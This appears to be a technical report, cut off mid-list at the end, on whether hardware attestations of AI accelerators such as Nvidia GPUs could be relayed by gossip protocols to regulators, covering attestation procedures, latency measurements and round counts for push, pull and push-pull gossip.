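# Relaying hardware attestations by gossip across AI accelerator clusters: speed, cost and forgery

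## Remote attestation and the case for relaying it

Remote attestation lets a machine prove its identity and the state of its software to another party, using data that its hardware has signed. Cloud customers use it to check that a rented server runs the software the operator promised. A company that ships an encrypted machine learning model inside a device can use it to decide whether to give the device the decryption key. AI policy researchers have proposed that a government or treaty body use it to check the identity and firmware of large numbers of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

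Remote attestation normally needs the two sides to be in contact. If they are not, other machines might pass the proof along. One way to do this is gossip, in which machines repeatedly exchange the information they hold with a few peers.

### One exchange, from challenge to verdict

Much of the vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, although people tend to call it a standard. It defines roles and messages and leaves the protocols to others.

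Remote attestation has three main roles. The prover is the machine whose state is in question (Birkholz and colleagues call it the "attester"). The verifier checks the prover's proof. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by letting the machine onto a network or keeping it off. One organisation can hold two roles at once. For example, a regulator that checks chips and then decides what to do about them would be both verifier and relying party.

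At the factory, the manufacturer installs a private signing key, called the attestation key, in the chip or has the chip generate one that never leaves it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone who trusts the manufacturer can recognise the chip's signature. The verifier separately obtains reference values, which are the measurements a healthy machine should produce.

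The verifier can start the exchange by sending a nonce, a random number that serves as a challenge. A protected part of the prover measures the machine's firmware and software, usually by computing a short cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of code. This often happens in stages as the machine starts up, with permanent boot code measuring the bootloader before running it and the bootloader measuring the operating system kernel. The protected part uses the attestation key to sign the measurements and the nonce together, then sends this signed package, called the evidence, to the verifier. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with its reference values, and applies its own policy to reach a verdict.

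The nonce stops a prover from replaying an old attestation, because nobody could have signed that number before the verifier chose it. However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that a fresh signature can cover stale measurements, since a machine may have taken them at boot, long before it signed them.

The verdict also has to affect something, such as access to data or permission to join a cluster. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes specifications for this kind of hardware, states that security is no better than before if a verifier just logs attestations where nobody checks them.

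The protected part of the prover is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine so that even the operating system cannot read or change what runs inside. Examples include Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have them. A TEE protects code and data while the processor is working on them, partly by encrypting memory, and it can attest to what it is running.

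Remote attestation has limits. A verifier can use the evidence to confirm that the code is the expected version, but that version may still have bugs. The Trusted Computing Group also warns that a malicious host can sometimes infer or influence what happens inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) through side channels, which are indirect leaks such as timing. In many TEEs, the only clock is outside the protected area, so the TEE cannot trust it. This becomes a problem when evidence is relayed, because the TEE cannot reliably timestamp it.

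### What a relay can carry

A relay is a machine that passes on proofs about other machines. It can carry either the original evidence or an attestation result, which is a verifier's judgement on that evidence, and the risks of the two are quite different.

The prover's own hardware signs the evidence. A relay can delay or drop it, but cannot change a measurement without breaking the signature, provided the attestation key has stayed secret. Any recipient can repeat the whole check, but needs certificates and reference values for every type of device involved, since evidence tends to be vendor-specific. Evidence also reveals a lot about a device. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who learns that a device runs a weak firmware version can target it more effectively, and they hold that a relay should not expect to be able to read the evidence it passes on.

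An attestation result bears the verifier's signature instead. This is more convenient because the recipient has to trust one verifier rather than a long list of manufacturers, and the result can use the same format for every vendor's chips. But a recipient who holds only the result cannot redo the check. If the verifier used an outdated policy, or an attacker had taken it over, a false result would still have a valid signature.

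A relayed attestation may be old, and a nonce shows that it is fresh only to the party that chose the nonce. Suppose one machine challenges an accelerator and passes the reply to a regulator an hour later. The regulator did not choose the nonce, so it cannot use it to tell how old the reply is. Signed timestamps would help if the prover has a trustworthy clock. The other option Birkholz and colleagues describe is an identifier that a central distributor periodically sends to everyone. The identifier dates the evidence roughly, but it makes all the participants depend on the distributor and on the network that delivers its messages.

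### Passport and background check

Birkholz and colleagues describe two standard routes for getting a verdict to the relying party, and both already involve a go-between.

In the passport route, the prover sends its evidence to a verifier and keeps the signed result it receives. It then shows that result to any relying party that requests it, much as a traveller shows the same passport at several borders. The process fails if the verifier is unreachable or rejects the evidence, or if the relying party rejects the result. Once the prover has the result, it can keep using it while the verifier is offline, as long as relying parties accept it as recent enough.

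In the background-check route, the prover gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the answer, much as an employer calls an applicant's former employers. The relying party needs a working connection to the verifier at the time of the check. It can use that connection to pass the verifier's nonce to the prover and the evidence back to the verifier, so the answer is fresh even though the prover and verifier never communicate directly.

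| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| What travels through the go-between | Attestation result | Evidence |
| Who carries it | The prover | The relying party |
| Verifier needed at the moment of use | No | Yes |

Neither route requires the carrier to be honest about the content. The passport holder would benefit from a better verdict but cannot forge one, because it does not have the verifier's key.

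Two other arrangements in the same document come closer to relaying across a cluster. In one, a large network router is made up of several modules, and only the main module can communicate with the verifier. It collects evidence from the others and sends it on with its own. An accelerator cluster in which only one machine can communicate with the verifier would have the same structure.

In the other arrangement, party A first checks machine B by attestation and, if satisfied, may then accept B as a verifier of other machines. This is a small case of transitive trust, the rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. The weakness is that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so A's check of B may be out of date by the time A relies on B's verdicts.

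### Why a regulator would want the state of many chips

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of AI through the hardware it depends on. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware suits this purpose because large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, possible to withhold and easy to count, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. To govern AI this way, a government has to know things about chips it does not own, for example to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance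 of AI Compute*, observes that such controls assume somebody can verify who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. A more speculative use for this knowledge is in international agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and START as possible models for future AI treaties, whose parties would need to verify one another's compliance.

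Attestation would answer part of this, because it could show that a chip is genuine, which chip it is and what firmware it runs, but it does not by itself show where the chip is. Many location schemes time a chip's replies to servers in known places and, like attestation, depend on a private key that the chip's owner cannot copy. Companies have begun to address location. Nvidia plans to make some cloud companies outside the United States confirm where the chips they hold are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

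Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. When a regulator monitors chips, however, the users themselves may be the attackers, as O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. In a cluster that relays its own attestations, the relays would belong to the party under inspection.

### When direct contact is missing

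A regulator who could reach every chip directly would have little need for relays. The usual argument for relays is that they reduce the number of attestations. *Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025), which proposes passing trust by gossip between machines with TEEs, starts from a network in which every machine must check every other. With N machines, that takes N² − N attestations, or 999,000 for a thousand machines. But a single regulator needs only N checks for N accelerators, and relaying cannot reduce that total, since somebody has to check each machine at least once. The better argument for a regulator is that relays can carry attestations from chips it can't reach directly, which might happen for several reasons.

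Some sites have no outside connection. O'Gara and colleagues report that many frontier AI developers want to improve their security with measures such as air gaps, which cut a system off from outside networks, and they think verification schemes should accommodate this where possible. The Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning for a US bill on chip location, suggests periodic on-site audits for such data centres instead. Gossip does not cross an air gap either. It could gather the state of a whole site onto one machine, but someone would still have to carry the record out or let an inspector in.

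Other connections are intermittent. A machine that is offline cannot answer a nonce. Some schemes also send the evidence to an outside service for validation, so a check can fail even when both machines are running if that service cannot be reached. Kocaoğullar and colleagues give Intel's SGX as an example of such a scheme.

They also point out that two machines from different makers may have no attestation protocol in common. A third machine that supports both machines' protocols can then vouch for each to the other. This matters a good deal for their own example, self-driving cars of different brands. It seems less pressing for a regulator, who could run verification software for each vendor.

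Finally, the owner may refuse, perhaps out of worry that a monitoring channel will leak trade secrets or do more than monitor. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over claims that the company's chips allowed location tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator attributed these accusations to unnamed American experts. The episode shows why an owner might turn a verifier away, though it is not an example of one doing so. Such an owner could conceivably find it easier to accept a single outgoing connection, which it can watch, than a connection from a foreign agency to every chip.

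Gossip spreads information through a network in which no single machine can be relied on to reach all the others. At intervals, each machine contacts a few peers, usually chosen at random, and they exchange what they have learned. One cycle of these exchanges is called a round. No machine needs to know the whole network, and machines can join or leave while it runs. In Kocaoğullar and colleagues' version, the information is a list of the machines that each participant already trusts. They justify passing this list on by transitive trust, assuming that a successful attestation is enough to trust a TEE completely and that the code inside has no vulnerabilities. These are strong assumptions when the person holding the chip has a motive to cheat.

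Suppose a regulator can reach one accelerator in a cluster of ten thousand, and that machine supplies a record of the other 9,999. Can the record replace direct contact with each of them, and what would the regulator have to trust to accept it? If the record consists of evidence, the regulator must trust the manufacturers' certificates and the chips' ability to keep their keys from their owners, and must be able to tell when each item was produced. If it consists of results, the regulator must also trust every machine that issued a verdict, in the state it was in at the time.

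## What one AI accelerator proves when it attests

Any record of ten thousand accelerators has to start with individual chips attesting to their own state. The best-documented example is Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator). Since the H100, these have had a confidential mode, which extends a TEE from the server's main processor (the CPU) to the GPU.

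To do this, a GPU has to belong to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create such machines.

Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by reading patents and intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. Some internal details are still unclear, such as which of the GPU's security processors performs which step.

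### From nonce to verdict

Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware should produce a different attestation key.

1. The verifier generates a nonce. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier is a program inside the confidential virtual machine.
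2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies one for its attestation key, signed with the device identity key, and one for the device identity key itself. The Nvidia driver supplies the other three, which lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier swaps that root for its own stored copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
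4. It sends the nonce to the GPU, which returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, and identifiers for the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU).
5. The verifier uses those identifiers to fetch the matching reference measurements from another Nvidia service. These files have their own certificate chain, which it also checks.
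6. It compares each measurement with the permitted values. A single mismatch fails the GPU. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

According to Nvidia, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware during start-up and while it runs, and the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU.

A match with the reference values shows that Nvidia published the firmware version, but not that it is up to date. The verifier looks up reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so old firmware would still match unless Nvidia had revoked the certificate behind those values. A regulator that wanted GPUs to have a particular firmware fix would need to set its own minimum version.

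### The services a verifier must reach

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* lists three online services used in the check. A verifier can compare the measurements locally or leave the whole check to Nvidia, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that even a local verifier normally uses two of these services.

| Nvidia service | What it supplies | Does a local verifier need it? |
|---|---|---|
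| Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service | Signed reference measurements | Yes |
| Certificate status (OCSP) service | Whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate | Yes |
| Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | The complete check, with a signed result | No |

An isolated site therefore cannot complete the standard check, even when the GPU and the verifier are in the same server. *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Nvidia's product for such sites, Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference and revocation data on site. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it.

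A client can trust a stored reference file for longer than a stored "not revoked" answer. The file for a given firmware version shouldn't change much, but the answer may be wrong a day later. The IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page on the reference service, notes that the service's replies include no caching instructions, so each client decides how long to keep a file.

Sites with a good connection depend on Nvidia too. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, forwards GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel (2026) warns that if NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a result, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which checks the evidence without calling NRAS but still gets its reference and revocation data from Nvidia.

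Nvidia's attestation services also raise a privacy concern. Nvidia collects users' IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, so a treaty body that relied on these services would reveal to an American company which chips it was checking and when.

### How long one attestation takes

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports attestation times for a server with one H200 GPU and Intel TDX. The system it describes, EnclaveX, adds an application check to the usual CPU and GPU checks. Over 100 runs, the CPU and GPU attestation took 1.1611 seconds on average. The application check, timed over another 100 runs, took 0.0147 seconds. The total is about 1.18 seconds, of which the application check accounts for about 1 percent.

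The 1 percent figure is rough. The application check's standard deviation was 0.1508 seconds, ten times its mean, so a few runs probably took far longer than the rest. The application was also a dummy program that exits immediately.

The 1.16 seconds for the CPU and GPU part was measured from when the prover began the attestation to when it had the verdict, so it includes collecting the evidence, sending it, checking it and returning the result. The paper does not break the time down by step, or between the CPU and the GPU.

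A distant verifier doing every check would probably take longer. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same server as the prover, so there was no network delay, and Intel's certificates were already in a local cache. They also skipped the CPU evidence, which Intel's standard library could not verify because the server was a pre-production model, and ignored the H200 measurements that their verifier did not recognise.

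The 1.18 seconds is the latency of one attestation on one machine. Ten thousand attestations in sequence would take a little over three hours, but a real verifier would run many at once, and the experiment did not test how many it could handle.

Attestation requests could also queue at the prover. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) presents a design for sharing one confidential virtual machine among parties who distrust each other, in which each party attests the machine before sending it anything. The paper tests AMD's interface for requesting reports under concurrent load, because parties who ask at the same time would have to wait if the interface handled requests one at a time. Peers in a cluster could face the same delay if many of them wanted fresh evidence from the same server.

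Separate machines can presumably attest in parallel. Dang and Nguyen (2026) report in *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks* that their system, which uses mutual attestation to exchange keys between TEEs, initialises a 100-node cluster in under 1.5 seconds. But that is a start-up time for a different kind of system and can't be converted into an attestation rate for GPUs.

### Several GPUs and their host

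AI servers often hold eight GPUs, and a verifier needs to check all of them and the CPU they depend on. Intel's Trust Authority accepts the CPU's evidence and reports from up to eight GPUs in one request. It verifies the CPU evidence, sends the GPU reports to Nvidia, and issues one signed response containing both results. The GPU section gives an overall pass or fail and details for each GPU. Attesting 10,000 GPUs in full eight-GPU servers would take 1,250 requests.

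In Intel's sample result, the GPUs' reports all use the same nonce. This indicates that the reports belong to the same request, but does not by itself prove that the GPUs are in the same server.

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, join the parts more tightly by putting the GPU report in the user-data field of the CPU's evidence. The CPU's signature then covers both, so nobody can swap in a different GPU report without invalidating the signature. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on clusters managed with Kubernetes, also includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the whole server, and treats the CPU as the anchor of trust.

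The GPU's evidence is then only as trustworthy as the CPU's. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine also effectively undermines the GPU's protection, and researchers have found several flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions.

Patidar and colleagues, who work at Manifold Labs and Intel, describe a live network whose servers belong to anonymous, untrusted owners. About every 72 minutes, a machine called a validator sends a nonce to a server, collects the combined evidence and forwards it to a central broker. The broker has Intel verify the CPU's signature, then checks the measurements and the GPU report. A server that fails gets no more work. Evidence makes only a single hop to a central verifier, which is far from gossip, but the network shows relays handling GPU evidence in production.

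The 72-minute cycle is also unusual. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A single check suits a customer who wants to verify a server before sending it a secret, but a regulator who wants to know a chip's current state would need repeated checks.

### Racks, clusters and disaggregated machines

On H100 and H200 servers, one confidential virtual machine can include eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. In this mode, Nvidia's attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), but the limit is still eight GPUs per virtual machine.

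The next step up is a rack, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia presents as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk on attesting such a rack as one system. In their summary, they call this a challenge and mention inconsistent implementations across the industry. They also raise the problem of binding components together so that nobody can substitute a part or pass off evidence from elsewhere. If this is still difficult within one vendor's rack, it is unlikely to be easier across a cluster.

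Few measurements exist at this scale. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) benchmarked a server with eight B200s in detail but did not measure attestation time or transfers between servers.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a more general method, for machines whose CPU, network card and other parts each have their own root of trust (the component that measures and signs). Google writes a signed policy for each machine. The policy lists every root of trust, with its unique hardware identity, the firmware it should run and the measurements it should report.

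To check a machine, Google's verifier sends nonces to a management controller, which routes each request to the right component and returns the signed answers. The controller only carries messages, so it needs no special trust and is in effect a relay inside the machine. Google stores the policy on the machine and sends revocation lists to verifiers in advance, so a verifier can finish the check without contacting any outside service. This is roughly what an isolated site would need.

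Google also reports that most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software updates rather than malice. A regulator monitoring many chips should therefore expect a lot of innocent failures.

Much less is public about other makers' accelerators. Schambach and colleagues mention that Graphcore's IPUs have TEEs, and Gu and colleagues cite research designs for IPUs and for NPUs, another family of AI chips. Google designed its scheme to work with open standards, so it could in principle cover an accelerator from any maker that supports them.

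### What the evidence leaves out

The GPU's evidence describes the chip and its firmware, and the CPU's evidence usually describes the software that started the virtual machine. Neither normally identifies the workload. Schambach and colleagues added their application check because an administrator with enough access to the cluster software could otherwise enter a confidential virtual machine after it had passed attestation. The check takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, which can confirm that an approved training program is running but doesn't reveal what model it is training or on what data. Nvidia's reference design, in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, also treats the workload's software image as something to sign and check separately.

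The evidence also does not show where the chip is. Patidar and colleagues make each virtual machine harder to move by tying it to the internet address it first attested from, but an internet address is weak evidence of physical location.

A bigger gap is that the procedure described here applies only to GPUs running in confidential mode. Owners may leave the mode off because it slows their chips. Asad and Grunseid found that on a well-configured Blackwell server, it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent when running models, but by 10 to 13 percent when training on eight GPUs. With standard software, the reduction when running models could reach 30 to 40 percent. Valid attestations also don't reveal chips that never attest, so a regulator would need a separate count of the chips on the site.

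Finally, all of this assumes that the hardware's keys stay secret. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and an owner has physical possession of the chip.

### Fingerprints without a vendor key

Many rented GPUs offer customers no vendor attestation. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify such chips using only software. Their program runs on the GPU as an ordinary job and measures how long each processing unit takes to read from different regions of memory. The delays form a pattern that depends on the chip's layout. The program condenses this pattern into a summary with cryptographic hashes, which a verifier can check without a GPU. Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs and make three claims, about identity, hardware class and location.

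To test identity, Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and found that the delays typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. A classifier then told its pattern apart from that of an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy. But these are different products with different numbers of processing units. A cluster may contain thousands of identical GPUs, so telling apart chips of the same model matters most there, and for that they rely on earlier research instead of their own results.

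The evidence on hardware class is more direct. The processing units of an H200 fall into two groups of 66, depending on which part of the memory system they reach fastest. A B200 has two groups of 74, one on each of its two silicon dies, and reading from the other die takes 30 extra cycles. An older V100 shows no such division. A cloud company that billed for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble imitating the B200's division.

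Network delays gave each machine's approximate location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the machine must be nearby. Measurements from 168 points around the world, after one impossible reading was discarded, placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. For the V100 the figure was 270 km. The owner can make a machine's position less certain by adding delay, but can't make a distant machine reply sooner than the speed of light allows.

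Alpay and Alpay consider vendor attestation, where it exists, stronger than their method. Their method does not check firmware, and the owner can refuse to run the program. The method also looks poorly suited to relaying, because no hardware key signs the summary. The hashes would reveal later changes to the summary, but anyone can hash invented numbers, so a distant verifier would have to trust whoever ran the test. The B200 and V100 location measurements are a partial exception, because they come from a public network where anyone can look them up.

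### When the evidence reaches a second verifier

As with any relayed evidence, only the verifier that chose the nonce can tell that a GPU's report is fresh. In the Manifold Labs network, the validator chooses the nonce and rejects evidence that doesn't contain it, while the broker checks the signatures and measurements. The broker can establish what state a server was in, but as Patidar and colleagues describe the process, it relies on the validator to know when the server was in that state. They limit the damage that one dishonest validator could do by having several validators check each server independently.

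A regulator receiving evidence through a cluster's own machines would be in the broker's position, except that the inspected party would own the machines that choose the nonces. That party could try to present last month's evidence as today's.

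## How gossip spreads a message and how many rounds it takes

Relayed evidence gets older at every step, so a regulator relying on it would need to know how long it takes to spread. Most of the theory comes from database research. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) gave the first full account of gossip, which had been presented at a conference two years earlier.

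Xerox had several hundred directory servers around the world and kept some directories on all of them. A server mailed each change to all the others, but the mail system sometimes lost messages, and servers did not always have a complete list of the others. At night the servers compared their copies in pairs. Whenever two copies differed, the servers mailed the correct entry to everyone again. For a directory with 300 copies, this could mean 90,000 messages in a night, and the traffic brought down the company's mail and file transfers.

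### Push, pull and push-pull

In Demers and colleagues' replacement, every entry has a timestamp, and a newer entry replaces an older one. At regular intervals each machine, A, picks another machine, B, at random. They can then exchange an entry in one of three ways:

- Push: if A's entry is newer, B copies it.
- Pull: if B's entry is newer, A copies it.
- Push-pull: whichever machine has the older entry copies the newer one.

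An attestation record could have the same form, with one timestamped entry per accelerator for its latest evidence. Demers and colleagues assume that timestamps are close to the real time, and accept that the method is of no practical use otherwise. This is a problem for attestation because many TEEs have no trusted clock.

The machines also need a rule for what to exchange and when to stop. In anti-entropy, two partners compare their whole databases and settle every difference, and they keep doing this indefinitely. This is very reliable but wasteful, because the two copies are usually almost identical. Partners can save traffic by first comparing checksums, which are short fingerprints of the whole database, and stopping if they match. That works badly when entries change often. If 100,000 accelerators each produced new evidence every 72 minutes, the interval in the Manifold Labs network,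 there would be about 23 changes a second and two copies would hardly ever match. To address this, Demers and colleagues have partners swap their recent changes before comparing checksums.

Rumour-mongering uses fewer resources. A machine that receives a new entry keeps offering it to random partners until it has contacted a set number that already had it. The machines can all stop offering it while a few still lack the entry. In Demers and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 sites, a push version that sent 4.5 messages per site missed 1.1 percent of the sites, while a pull version with the same traffic missed 0.058 percent.

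If those shares held for 100,000 accelerators, push would miss 1,100 machines and pull would miss 58. A regulator reading the record on one of those machines would find an entry missing or out of date, and could not tell whether the rumour had stopped spreading before it arrived or the chip had never attested. Demers and colleagues recommend occasionally running anti-entropy as a backup, which eventually delivers every entry to every machine.

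### Fast growth and a slow tail

Theorists usually study how a single message spreads from one machine through a complete network, where every machine can contact every other. All machines act in step, and each contacts one random partner per round. Machines that have the message are called "informed".

Under push, the number of informed machines almost doubles each round at first, because nearly every call reaches a machine that lacks the message. Later, most calls go to machines that already have it. If a share x of the machines lacks the message at the start of a round, a share of about x·e^(x−1) still lacks it at the end. When x is close to zero, about 37 percent of the remaining machines get no call in that round.

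Under this rule, about 1,000 of 100,000 machines have the message after 10 rounds, about 43,000 after 16 and about 96,000 after 20. Reaching the last few thousand takes about nine more rounds.

Boris Pittel proved in 1987 that push takes about log₂ n + ln n rounds to reach all n machines. The first term comes from the doubling and the second from the slow tail. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (Daknama, Panagiotou and Reisser, 2020) refined the average to log₂ n + ln n + 1.18. That is 29.3 rounds for 100,000 machines, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula also fits the older simulations well. It gives 18 rounds for 1,000 machines, and the last site received the update after 17.7 rounds in the most thorough version of push that Demers and colleagues simulated.

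Pull has the opposite pattern. It can start slowly, because the first informed machine has to wait for another machine to call it, but it finishes quickly. Near the end, a machine stays uninformed only if it calls another uninformed machine, so the uninformed share roughly squares each round, for example from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

Push-pull is fast both at the start and at the end. Early on, each informed machine makes one call and receives one on average, so the number of informed machines roughly triples each round. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) gives the average number of rounds for n machines as log₃ n + log₂ ln n, to within a constant. For 100,000 machines, the first term is about 10.5 and the second, which people sometimes leave out, adds about 3.5.

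| | Average rounds | For 100,000 machines | At 1 second per round | At 60 seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log₂ n + ln n + 1.18 | 29 | 29 seconds | 1,760 seconds (29 minutes) |
| Pull | log₂ n + log₂ ln n | 20 | 20 seconds | 1,210 seconds (20 minutes) |
| Push-pull | log₃ n + log₂ ln n | 14 | 14 seconds | 840 seconds (14 minutes) |

A round can't be shorter than the exchange it contains. In the EnclaveX test, one CPU and GPU attestation took almost 1.2 seconds, so one-second rounds are realistic only if the machines pass on evidence they already have.

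### How many messages it takes

Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues showed in *Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2000) that push-pull also needs fewer copies of the message. The number of copies sent per machine grows with log n under push, but only with log log n under push-pull, because most of the copying happens in a few rounds at the end. Log log n barely increases as n grows.

The saving depends on when the machines stop sending, because stopping too early leaves many machines without the message and stopping too late produces many useless copies. Karp and colleagues therefore give each machine a counter. In each round, a machine compares its count with those of the machines it communicates with, and raises its own if more of them have an equal or higher count than have a lower count or no message. A high count suggests that the message is already widespread, so a machine that reaches one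 continues for a few more rounds and then stops.

Karp and colleagues also argued that no method of this kind could do much better. *Optimal epidemic dissemination* (Mercier, Hayez and Matos, 2017) contradicts this by showing that about one message per machine can be enough, with the number of rounds still proportional to ln n.

These results are for one message spreading to every machine. A regulator who reads the record on a single machine needs the reverse, where evidence from every machine reaches that one. Under push-pull, this takes the same number of rounds on average. Reversing the order of the rounds would turn every path from the chosen machine into a path back to it, and because partners are random, the reversed order is equally likely.

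The messages would be much larger, though. Karp and colleagues' model doesn't limit the size of an exchange, and a complete record for 100,000 machines would take up 100 megabytes even at one kilobyte per machine. The round counts hold only if the machines can exchange that much in one round.

### Sparse links and bottlenecks

Real networks are rarely complete, and missing links can slow gossip a lot. *Quasirandom Rumor Spreading* (2010) reports an experiment on a network of 4,096 machines, each linked to only 12 others. Push took 45.5 rounds on average, compared with the formula's 21.5 for a complete network of that size. A variant in which each machine works through a list of its neighbours, instead of choosing afresh each time, took 40.4 rounds.

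Bottlenecks slow gossip even more. In *Fast Gossip-Based Rumor Spreading Using Small Messages*, Dufoulon, Moses and Pandurangan (2026) give the example of two complete networks, in which every machine is linked to every other, joined by a single link. Suppose each network has 50,000 machines. The message spreads through the first in about 13 rounds of push-pull, but it crosses only when one of the two machines at the ends of the joining link picks the other from its 50,000 possible partners. The chance of that is about 1 in 25,000 per round, so crossing takes about 25,000 rounds on average. That is about seven hours with one-second rounds and 17 days with one-minute rounds, even though no two machines are more than three steps apart.

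A network's conductance measures how severe its bottlenecks are. It is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when every group of machines has many links to the rest. When machines choose partners at random, the number of rounds push-pull needs is at most on the order of log n divided by the conductance. The conductance of the two clusters is close to zero.

Machines can avoid this delay by not choosing partners purely at random. In Dufoulon and colleagues' method, the machines in a well-connected group combine compressed summaries of their links to find one that leads out of the group, then send the message over it. For the two clusters, the number of rounds then grows with log n instead of n. Earlier methods could also do this, but some of their messages grew in proportion to the size of the network. The new method keeps messages small, but every machine has to know in advance two numbers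 that describe the network's bottlenecks. An operator who already knows where the link between the clusters is could presumably tell the machines at its ends to use it every round, which would bring the total to roughly 30 rounds.

Xerox had the opposite problem with its bottleneck. Servers chose partners regardless of distance, so too many exchanges crossed the Atlantic. Together, two transatlantic links carried about 80 exchanges per round, while the average link carried fewer than six. Demers and colleagues made servers favour nearby partners. When this preference was strong in simulations, traffic on the transatlantic link to England fell from 75.7 exchanges per round to 2.4, but the time to reach the last server rose from 7.8 rounds to 13.3.

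If an AI company has several sites and only one gateway machine at each can contact the others, random gossip will rarely use the connections between sites. If every machine can contact every other, gossip could overload those connections.

### Lost calls and absent machines

Gossip copes fairly well with lost messages, because if one call fails, another machine will probably deliver the same message. Doerr and Kostrygin's formulas allow for calls that fail at random. If one call in ten fails, push-pull still takes about 15 rounds to reach 100,000 machines. If half fail, push-pull takes about 26 rounds and push about 51. When calls can fail, push-pull loses its very fast finish, since an uninformed machine can stay uninformed because its call failed.

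Busy machines have a similar effect. The usual formulas assume that a machine can answer any number of calls in one round. Doerr and Kostrygin find that if it can answer only one call per round, push-pull takes about 20 rounds instead of 14. Near the end, informed machines keep calling each other and block calls from machines that still need the message. If informed machines stop making calls once the message reaches a certain age, push-pull takes about 18 rounds.

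A call to an offline machine also fails, so having a tenth of the machines offline should slow the rest only slightly. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) gives a related guarantee for its own push-only method. Even if a fixed share of machines, chosen at random, crashes at any time, the others still get the message within a constant multiple of the normal time.

Absent machines receive nothing until they return. Demers and colleagues found that in a network of several hundred sites, there was a good chance of at least one being unreachable for hours or even days. With 100,000 accelerators, a regulator should expect some to be missing from any recent record.

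### SWIM, a gossip system in everyday use

Many companies already use gossip to keep track of which of their servers are running. An older method is for every server to send a regular "heartbeat" message to every other. The traffic then grows with the square of the number of servers, and 100,000 of them would send about ten billion messages per interval. Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002), in *SWIM*, replaced heartbeats with random checks and used gossip to spread the results. In each period, every member of the group does the following:

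1. It sends a short message, a ping, to one other member and waits for a reply.
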